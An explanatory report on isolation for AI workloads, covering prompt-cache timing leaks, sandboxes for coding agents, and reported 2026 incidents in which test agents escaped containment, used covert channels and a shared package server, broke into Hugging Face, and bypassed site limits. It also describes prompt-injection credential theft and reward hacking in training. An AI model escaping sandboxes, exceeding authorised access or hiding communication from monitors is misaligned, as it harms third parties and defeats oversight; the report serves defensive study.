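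Differences in prompts help to explain why researchers disagree about separate caches. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gain. Gu's expectation suits private conversations, but agents' prompts often begin with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. When Sun and colleagues modelled this case by placing five public sets of agent instructions in front of real conversations, complete separation cost between 2.29 and 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that separate caches also use more memory.

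Gu and colleagues had also mentioned delaying each fast reply until it looked like a slow one, which would still save the provider computing time. Sun and Xiao showed that this does not fully hide the time saved, because a busy server starts the next request as soon as it can. Requests waiting behind the fast one therefore finish sooner, and their senders can notice. On the researchers' own server, running at up to half its capacity, a single test detected stored texts of 256 tokens or more almost perfectly. Random delays made the test nearly useless only when they averaged about 9 to 16 times the time saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

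Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any method of hiding reuse from ordinary customers, meaning those within normal limits on how much they can send:

largest average gain = R × k × ε

R is the range of the benefit, such as a waiting time between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds, and k is the number of other accounts that sent the text. The permitted leak, ε, measures how much a customer's observations may differ depending on whether another account's text was available for reuse, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete certainty. If three other accounts sent the text and ε is 0.01, a customer can gain at most 30 milliseconds on average. If ε is 0, the gain is 0, so customers can't benefit from each other's text without also learning something about it.

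A provider can still skip repeated work and keep the savings for itself if it answers no sooner than it otherwise would. In 1973 Lampson similarly proposed slowing a program down until it matched a load fixed in advance. On a modern server, delaying the answer mostly produces idle time, and the provider has to add some extra delay because it can't predict exactly how long the skipped work would have taken.

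Other designs share only some of the text. *CachePrune* shares what it classifies as not sensitive. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates text only after a second customer has reused it. Sun and Xiao could still detect the first reuse, and the system's marks on reused text became a new source of leaks.

Sun and colleagues propose that the operator share only public instructions it has checked in advance, and keep everything after them separate for each customer. In their model, this cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than sharing everything and exposed none of the private text. A stranger might still learn that someone was using a particular set of public instructions, which is usually harmless. Resellers cannot yet rely on this approach, because none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered them a customer label that the provider would enforce.

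## Sandboxes for AI agents, 2023 to mid-2026

Prompt caches can expose customers who send only text to a model. AI agents also run code, so their makers have to decide which machine runs it and what else it can access.

### What an agent needs from its sandbox

An ordinary program does roughly what its author wrote, so an administrator can work out beforehand which files and network addresses it needs. A coding agent chooses its commands as it works. It needs a shell, which lets it run any program on the machine, and permission to install packages that strangers wrote. It uses the network to reach its model, download those packages and read documentation. Many coding agents also have to build and run containers.

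Some agent workloads need a sandbox that starts quickly. According to *Sandlock*, a single task may start installers, tests and short pieces of Python dozens of times per minute. Other workloads need a sandbox that holds little memory while idle. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud agents that run for hours and sit nearly idle whenever they wait for the model.

An agent can do damage by mistake or because of something it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If the agent can read private files and use the network, it can send those files to the attacker. It often needs both abilities for legitimate work, so removing either one makes it less useful.

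The first popular products of 2023 ran code in different places. ChatGPT ran Python on OpenAI's servers, while Auto-GPT, an open-source agent, ran on the user's own computer and by default asked for approval before each step. Anthropic later used both arrangements, as its *How we contain Claude across products* explains. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so it is safer but can do less. Claude Code runs on the user's computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

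Other early sandboxes were ordinary containers. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* presented an experimental preview that ran agents in containers with access to the user's project folder. Anthropic supplied a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended.

### Why approvals wore thin

Claude Code's users tired of its permission prompts within weeks, according to Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

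People who check every command carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, they will approve 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read.

Users' settings are better evidence that they wanted to get rid of permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as approving everything, because such a program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

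Anthropic also directly tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

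The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own projects weren't at risk, though they also knew they were being evaluated. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so were more likely to reach 50. Anthropic was also using the study to promote an alternative to prompts. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at several times the 13.6% rate and still miss most of them.

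### Sandboxes sold as fewer interruptions

Anthropic introduced a local sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, and its *Beyond permission prompts* gave approval fatigue as the reason. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, which builds restricted environments from namespaces. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and a proxy outside the sandbox restricts their network traffic to approved sites. Both limits are necessary, because without the network limit a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit it could change the system to escape the network limit.

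Claude Code works within these limits without asking for permission. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use. This figure reflects convenience for Anthropic's staff and doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop. Users also had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

Cursor, which makes a programming editor with a built-in agent, added a similar sandbox on macOS in version 2.0. Its users had been writing lists of commands that the agent could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that even a harmless-looking entry such as the file-search command *find* gave the agent more power than users intended. Cursor chose to run commands automatically in a sandbox without network access rather than make the lists more detailed. Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed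 ones. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 84%, because an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt.

Docker made the same pitch for its own product, arguing that a user who has to approve every action becomes the bottleneck. A sandbox normally restricts what a program can do, but these companies could offer theirs as a way to let the agent do more.

Many people still ran coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* reports an informal survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Most of the 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the extra safety wasn't worth the effort. People who had used a sandbox complained most often about network connections, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files with the host. The respondents came from the researcher's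 contacts and university forums, and a third worked in security, so use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

Anthropic called sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new tool needs configuration and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the process sandboxes built into agents may need kernel features that are missing inside a container, and may then fall back to weaker protection without notifying the user.

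In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, another way to reduce prompts. A second model checks each potentially risky action and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond the user's request. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, too few cases for a precise rate. It blocked 89% of the commands from the later study with paid testers.

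This kind of checker looks for actions that the user did not authorise, so it can do little when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included routine instructions, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* therefore recommended using the new mode inside an isolated environment.

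### A kernel for each agent

The local sandboxes of Claude Code and Cursor share the host's kernel. In April 2026 Docker launched a version of Docker Sandboxes that gives each agent session its own microVM. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains why the company rejected the alternatives. General-purpose virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Running without a sandbox put the whole computer at risk. Isolates, separate areas of memory inside a JavaScript engine such as Chrome's V8, started quickly but could not install system packages or run an ordinary shell.

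Docker objected to running coding agents in containers because the agents often need to create containers themselves. They do this through the Docker daemon, a background service with extensive rights over the machine. An agent that can send commands to the host's daemon can use those rights against the host. Running a second daemon inside the agent's container avoids this, but normally requires privileges that weaken the container's isolation. Docker therefore gave each microVM its own kernel and Docker daemon. The agent can have administrator rights inside the microVM and start any containers there without gaining rights on the host.

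Firecracker runs only on Linux, so Docker wrote its own software to create microVMs with the virtualization features built into macOS, Windows and Linux. Speed mattered, Docker said, because "if the sandbox is slow, developers skip it". It said the microVMs started fast enough that there was "no tradeoff", but did not say how long they took.

The case for a full virtual machine was weaker than Docker suggested, because an agent can have its own Docker daemon without one. A day earlier, gVisor developers Perot and Chen (2026) had shown this in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, running three agents, a web browser and a Docker daemon inside gVisor on a Linux server. The daemon needed some extra settings, and they did not measure its speed.

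On a Mac the choice is less clear-cut, because Linux containers there already need a Linux virtual machine, as *SideKernel* notes for several container-based products. Giving each agent its own microVM mainly keeps it from sharing that virtual machine with other agents and the developer's other containers.

In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer's account on the company's blog, building the same website from scratch took 104.6 seconds on the host and 88.6 seconds in the sandbox, a difference the developer attributed to normal variation. This single test on one project suggests that sandboxing need not slow a long build much, though it can't establish that the overhead is zero. The build also ended with an error, which took 30 minutes to trace to a component that expected memory pages of a different size. Sandboxes did not share stored container files, so each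 needed its own copies. The developer also warns that start-up delays add up for anyone who creates dozens of sandboxes per minute.

An agent running on a separate kernel can still harm the host through the files it shares with its user. Docker Sandboxes shares the project folder with the host because the user wants the agent to change those files. A hijacked agent could add a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically when a developer saves a new version of the code. The next time the developer did so, the hook would run on the host with the developer's permissions. Network limits have a similar gap, because the proxy approves a site without checking what the agent sends to it. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to publish private files there.

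Anthropic met this second problem in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent ran in a virtual machine that could reach Anthropic's service, which it needed to use the model. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account through that approved address. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials. It reported that the hypervisor and gVisor had been dependable, and that the failure was in a component it had built itself.

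Services that run agents for many customers also chose strong boundaries. E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker microVMs, according to *SideKernel*, and Wu and colleagues name Amazon Bedrock AgentCore as another platform that uses microVMs. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for companies that run their own servers, lets the operator choose the boundary. According to the project's *gVisor Isolation*, operators can add gVisor with one extra line in a configuration file, or use Kata Containers if they want a separate kernel.

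| Product | Boundary | Start-up time | Date of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Seconds, according to Docker | May 2026 |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Container, with gVisor or Kata as an option | About 200 ms for gVisor alone | April 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | MicroVM | About 100 ms if it uses Firecracker | September 2026 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms for Firecracker alone | October 2026 |
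| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms for Firecracker alone | October 2026 |

*Sandlock* gives the times in milliseconds as approximate figures for the underlying technology. A customer also waits for the service to prepare files, tools and a network connection, so these times don't measure the product itself.

*SideKernel* lists 22 sandboxes for agents, 12 of which give each sandbox its own kernel. However, the sandboxes built into the major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, share the host's kernel, and these are the ones most developers already have. The paper also introduces a microVM sandbox of the same name and compares it with four others in 23 tests of features that users had asked for in a survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. The tests recorded whether a feature existed, not how safe it was,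 and SideKernel's own features were chosen from the same survey answers. SideKernel deliberately gives up some protection for convenience, for example by automatically making any network port that the agent opens available on the host.

Buyers had few independent ways to check such products. Willison (2026) complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

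### The case for lighter sandboxes

*Sandlock* presents a sandbox for agents that start a new sandbox for each command. It uses the host's Linux kernel and needs no administrator rights. The kernel directly enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising program handles only decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which website it contacts.

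On a six-core workstation, running a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and roughly 264 in Docker, 44 times as long. An agent that runs 30 commands per minute would spend about 0.2 seconds of each minute running them in Sandlock or 8 seconds in Docker. The database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as on the bare machine, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check every network message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, compared with 19 in Docker, but the added delay is trivial next to the time taken by a call to a language model.

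Docker Sandboxes avoids most of this start-up time by keeping one microVM for the whole session, but every command then has the same access. If each command has its own sandbox, one can read private data without network access while another uses the network without access to that data, which limits what a prompt injection can do. Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and its designers recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine.

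Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on servers around the world, promotes isolates as an even lighter option. Many isolates can share one process, so a new one doesn't need its own kernel or process. Isolates suit an agent that writes a little JavaScript to call a few services, but not one that has to install a compiler. Docker objects that security flaws are found more often in V8 than in mature hypervisors. Isolates that share a process also lack the protection against Spectre that Chrome gained by giving each website its own process, so their operator needs other defences.

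Other researchers kept the virtual machine and tried to reduce its overhead. Wu and colleagues noticed that an agent's microVM keeps memory it no longer needs. When the agent runs a large test, the host supplies more memory, and much of it stays with the microVM after the test ends. The host can't easily take it back because it can't distinguish the finished test's pages from those of the harness, the program that calls the model and runs its commands.

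Their system, Tide, puts the harness and each command in separate regions of memory. When a command finishes, the microVM signals the host to discard that command's whole region. During a long wait for the model, the host can move the harness's memory to disk and bring it back when the answer arrives. Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six tasks with three harnesses. Tide reduced the memory held over time by 45.3%, 41.0% and 34.2% for the three harnesses, which took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively. The researchers subtracted the memory already in use at the start of each test, so the saving on a complete microVM would be smaller. They used only one recorded run per task and harness.

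Confidential virtual machines make the memory problem worse. The processor protects their memory even from the cloud company that owns the server, but they are large and slow to start. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of about 500 such machines on a server with AMD's version of the technology, and a start time of about 18 seconds each. The paper's system, Omega, puts many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and separates them with sandboxes and processor privilege levels.

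Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than a confidential virtual machine, and used about a tenth of the memory when many idle agents ran at once. It started agents 65 times faster than an ordinary virtual machine, but that machine took 6.5 seconds, far longer than a microVM needs. A more serious limitation is that the prototype did not yet include the separation by privilege level. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate test that adding it would slow agents by no more than 0.03%. Until someone builds and tests the complete system, its speed is better established than its isolation between agents. Omega would strengthen the boundary against the cloud company while letting agents share more with each other.

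### Incidents or tools that already existed?

The tools for isolating agents existed long before the agents did. gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker had all appeared by the end of 2018, and Seatbelt and bubblewrap were also established. Hosted services had reason to use such tools from the start because, like Amazon's Lambda, they ran unpredictable code for strangers, and they had no weaker default to replace.

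Anthropic logged internal incidents in which agents deleted remote copies of code, uploaded an engineer's access token and tried to change a production database. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a hostile project run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Docker published a series called *Coding Agent Horror Stories* to show how its product could contain such failures. Docker also cited, on its blog, a March 2026 attack in which criminals replaced a popular security scanner with a version that stole passwords and keys.

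These cases support having some boundary, but few support a separate kernel. Most involved agents or programs that already had permission to do the damage, and the scanner attack did not involve an agent. Anthropic mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but does not describe the boundary they got past. The better-known containment failures began in July 2026, too late to have prompted any of these designs.

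At the time, companies gave mostly practical reasons for sandboxing agents. Anthropic wanted fewer permission prompts, and Docker wanted agents to run containers safely on a laptop. Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine because office workers could not be expected to judge shell commands. Incidents made these products easier to sell, but existing, low-overhead isolation tools and the wish to leave agents unattended explain their timing better.

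By mid-2026 little of this met the test for re-tightening. Claude Code's sandbox and the stronger settings in Kubernetes Agent Sandbox were optional, and Docker Sandboxes was a separate product that developers had to install. Cowork had a strict default from its first version, but Anthropic then loosened it. At first the program that directed the agent ran inside the virtual machine with the agent's commands, so Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic kept the commands inside but moved the program to the host, so that the program could still respond and help the user fix the problem. It also moved out the local connectors that link the agent to other software, partly because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them.

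## The containment failures of 2026 and what was tightened

AI companies also run agents internally. They train new models by having them attempt tasks on real computers, then test them before deciding what to release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their restricted environment through a service that many test runs shared. They reached the internet and broke into parts of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

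### What the test runs shared

In a technical report that August, OpenAI described how its research environment had worked before the incident. Each run had its own container, which gave the agent a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, so some tasks could run without the internet while others had limited browsing.

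The containers still relied on shared services. Agents often need to install packages, and OpenAI did not want every container to contact public package sites directly. It ran its own package server, using a commercial product called Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. This also made installation more reliable. But the server needed some internet access, and agents in many separate runs could reach it.

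Many runs also used the same credential for the package server. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one credential is much easier to manage than a new one for every run. But the server can't use a shared credential to tell runs apart, and all the other runs may be able to access a file that one run leaves there. For tasks that needed browsing, OpenAI provided a shared web cache, which fetched pages under central rules and saved staff from securing a separate connection for each run.

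Large cloud companies had made a similar choice when they let their own employees' programs share a kernel and reserved virtual machines for outsiders' programs. OpenAI's test runs all belonged to OpenAI, so sharing services among them probably looked safe.

The tests made that assumption risky. One of them, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because blocking those requests would have hidden what the models could do. The main model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and customers could already use a version of it.

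### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the tests before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package server, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
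| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the server |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
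| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the package server's access rights | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found a link to an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and cut off the research containers' network access |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The June alert was easy to misread, since a hacking test produces signs of hacking even when it goes as planned. The evidence on 5 July was much stronger, because the agents had taken over a machine that was not part of their task. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, but test runs could still reach the package server, and the server could still reach the internet. Agents were online again early on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

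The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and investigators linked this alert to the break-in only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. By then the agents had had unauthorised internet access for 12 days.

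OpenAI already used models to read other models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied this monitoring to these tests. It later estimated that its improved system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had studied the incident closely while improving its monitoring.

### Separate kernels and two network layers

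On 20 July OpenAI required every run in this research environment to use a microVM. At first it blocked all outgoing network traffic, and it later removed the package server. It also stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where the models could execute code or use online tools, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI paused this training for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

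Besides responding to the incident, OpenAI was acting on early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might well have done so. Some of the new restrictions might therefore have come without the incident, though perhaps later. The microVM rule came on the day OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion, more than two weeks before the conclusion about Astra.

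The lasting design requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code and puts two separate network controls around them. One works at the sandbox and the other in the wider group of machines on which the sandboxes run. OpenAI also added controls to stop a hijacked program or service from changing its own network limits. If the two layers fail independently, the chance of finding a gap in both is small:

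chance of a way out = chance that the first layer fails × chance that the second fails

If two independent layers each had a 2% chance of containing a usable gap, the chance that both did would be 0.04%. That calculation doesn't hold if both layers make an exception for the same service, because a flaw in that service gets an attacker through both. In July, blocking direct internet access achieved little because the package server offered an indirect route. OpenAI's new rules therefore also cover indirect routes, and the company is restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

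OpenAI has not put a total price on these changes, but it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is far more than the 0.1% to 6% that Gregg expected Netflix to lose to the Meltdown repair. However, OpenAI's estimate varies widely between types of work and excludes the virtual machines and network controls.

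When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff immediately. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### The lapse of 20 September

The new controls failed within five weeks of that announcement. On 20 September, a model training on an information-search task was not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfigured name server, which translates website names into network addresses, let it send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing the improvements in August.

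Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the run was still slow. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection. If staff had received a critical alert after 15 minutes and followed the 30-minute rule, they would have stopped the run after about 45 minutes.

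OpenAI paused its most advanced training again for 11 days, until 1 October. Including the two-week pause in the summer, it had paused for 25 of the 73 days after 20 July, about a third of the time. The two pauses did not cover exactly the same work, and smaller projects continued, so OpenAI lost less than a third of its research. Still, few companies in the earlier history of computer isolation stopped their main work for so long to repair a boundary.

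The September lapse probably caused far less harm than July's, but it showed that the August repairs had left a similar gap. In both cases, OpenAI had blocked the direct route to the internet but left open a supporting service that could pass messages out. The full extent of the September lapse was uncertain. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research company, had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

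### Training without the live internet

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to cut live internet access for a whole category of work. It did so on 9 October for all its internal evaluations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching pages.

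Some of these cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world effects were minimal and that the cases were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. The problem also differed from OpenAI's because several of the cases involved misuse of websites that the models could already reach. A stronger sandbox would not stop a model from submitting the wrong form on a site it has permission to visit, but cutting off access to the live web would.

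*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of this behaviour happened in Anthropic's everyday internal use as well as in tests. The cut applied to the tests.

OpenAI went further two weeks later, announcing in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that it would train and evaluate its most advanced models offline. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. According to Constantin, a few outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor the tests.

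A stored copy is less useful than the live web because it lacks pages that nobody saved, and a model can't use it to practise on services that respond to its actions, such as booking sites. OpenAI had used its package server and web cache to make tasks more realistic without opening the network completely, and it has now given up some of that realism.

The change counts as a re-tightening because it altered a default and required OpenAI to give something up. It is too early to know whether it will last, because fewer than seven weeks had passed by early December. OpenAI said it would keep the rule until better safeguards were available, which leaves room to relax it.

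### Attacking the new defences

Before relying on the new environment, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack it. The models tried to reach the live internet, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, and in some of them OpenAI gave the models source code and technical documents.

DIGIT reports that in several experiments the agents combined software flaws to escape from microVMs and run code on the host. They also found flaws in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel, Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, the open-source software on which Docker builds its products.

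Agents in separate virtual machines also signaled each other through the timing of shared processor caches, without a network connection or shared writable files. Other channels used shared storage or competition for processor time. OpenAI said most were slow and hard to use, and it added monitoring for them.

These were covert channels of the kind Lampson had described in 1973. Programmers can rewrite a program that leaks by accident, but this doesn't help when the sender is leaking deliberately. Even a slow channel can be enough, since a password or a short description of a flaw contains very little data.

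OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to escape that its monitors would not detect, but it expected future models to find flaws it did not know about. The tests were harsher than what happened in July in one respect, because OpenAI told these agents to look for weaknesses and helped some of them. The company had also rebuilt its defences before the tests. The results therefore do not show how often models would try to escape during ordinary work.

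### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that one run with an unreleased cybersecurity model found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary program full control of the kernel. The run also produced a patch for each flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw, or about $1.2 million in total, at the prices OpenAI charges for its models.

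This figure excludes the cost of developing the model and the work Linux developers do to check the patches. It still weakens the case for sharing a kernel, because operators have long assumed that finding a new kernel flaw takes a skilled person a lot of time. If finding a flaw costs about as much as a laptop, an attacker with a comparable model could look for a new one whenever the old one stopped working.

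Not all 948 flaws would let a program out of a container, because many containers block some of the system calls an attacker would need. A microVM adds a second barrier, but its host often runs Linux too. In August, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) described an OpenAI model escaping from an ordinary virtual machine even after the tester had installed the latest software.

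The same method helps defenders. OpenAI reported that Linux developers were patching the flaws quickly, and each patch closes a possible route to everyone. It found that stronger models discovered more flaws, so there are probably more than 948. For some time, the advantage may go to whichever side searches first and installs updates fastest.

### An ordinary failure or a new capability?

Commentators disagreed about what the July escape had shown. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* reported that an OpenAI engineer had publicly explained, two weeks earlier, how the company prevented almost exactly this kind of escape, and blamed the failure on "a more traditional culprit". After the September lapse, Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, questioned whether AI companies understood cybersecurity well enough and argued that technical brilliance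 was no substitute for experience in the field.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI sells its models, so it has an interest in stressing how powerful they are. But its later reports also included much that was embarrassing, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

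Much of the evidence supports the simpler explanation. Many runs shared a credential and could reach a server with internet access. Staff saw the problem in May and again in June, and restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. On 19 July, agents also used a Linux flaw that was already public but that OpenAI had not yet patched on that machine. Similar failures had happened before, as in Azurescape, where a single token undid the separation between customers' virtual machines.

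The strongest evidence for a new capability came after OpenAI's first repair. By 7 July OpenAI had removed the shared credential and closed the known flaw, but within about a day agents had found another way out through the same server, using several flaws unknown to its maker, JFrog. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

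These explanations are compatible, because poor separation left a route open and the models could find it without human help. Good separation probably would have helped a great deal in July. One agent had gained control of the virtual machine around its container, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it from reaching the internet until it turned to the package server. October's tests suggest that good separation may not be enough in future, because the agents escaped from microVMs in an environment that OpenAI had just strengthened.

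Training also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that it may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. When tools were missing or broken, models sometimes completed a task by exploiting their environment, and training reinforced this. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Better isolation would limit the damage from such behaviour without removing its causes.

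### What changed for customers

Most of the new restrictions applied to research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the summer pause. OpenAI's August announcements did not include a stronger default sandbox for customers' agents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treated containment during research separately from the protection of released products.

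OpenAI's reason was that its products already had protections that the July tests lacked. These protections include instructions to stay within bounds and classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks. Codex, its coding agent, can also have a second model review risky actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That reduction is in how often models attempt attacks, and the sandbox still has to stop the attempts that remain.

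OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data. But Kahn reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, and that in some of them agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. In those cases, OpenAI had not fully separated its research from its products.

The repairs helped customers of other companies more directly. JFrog fixed its package server for all its users, and anyone who ran gVisor, Kata Containers, Moby or Linux could install OpenAI's fixes. An operator who already kept agents in gVisor could make the sandbox safer with an update, without giving up the speed or features that OpenAI had sacrificed in its own research.

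## What set off each re-tightening

OpenAI gave up weeks of training and then live internet access after its models broke into another company's systems. Earlier re-tightenings seldom followed an actual break-in. Vendors more often acted on a demonstration by researchers, but several accurate warnings changed very little.

### Twelve episodes compared

The table includes four episodes that mostly left the usual default in place: the attacks published in 2005 and 2009, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and the alert at OpenAI in June 2026. Without them, the table could not show why some warnings worked and others failed.

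| Episode | Shared component | How long people had known the risk | Trigger | Who could change the default | Cost accepted | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Threading, 2005 | Processor core and caches | In principle since 1973 | Percival's theft of a key | Intel, or each operating system's developers | Up to 15% of speed, on the few systems that changed | FreeBSD's default varied; most never changed |
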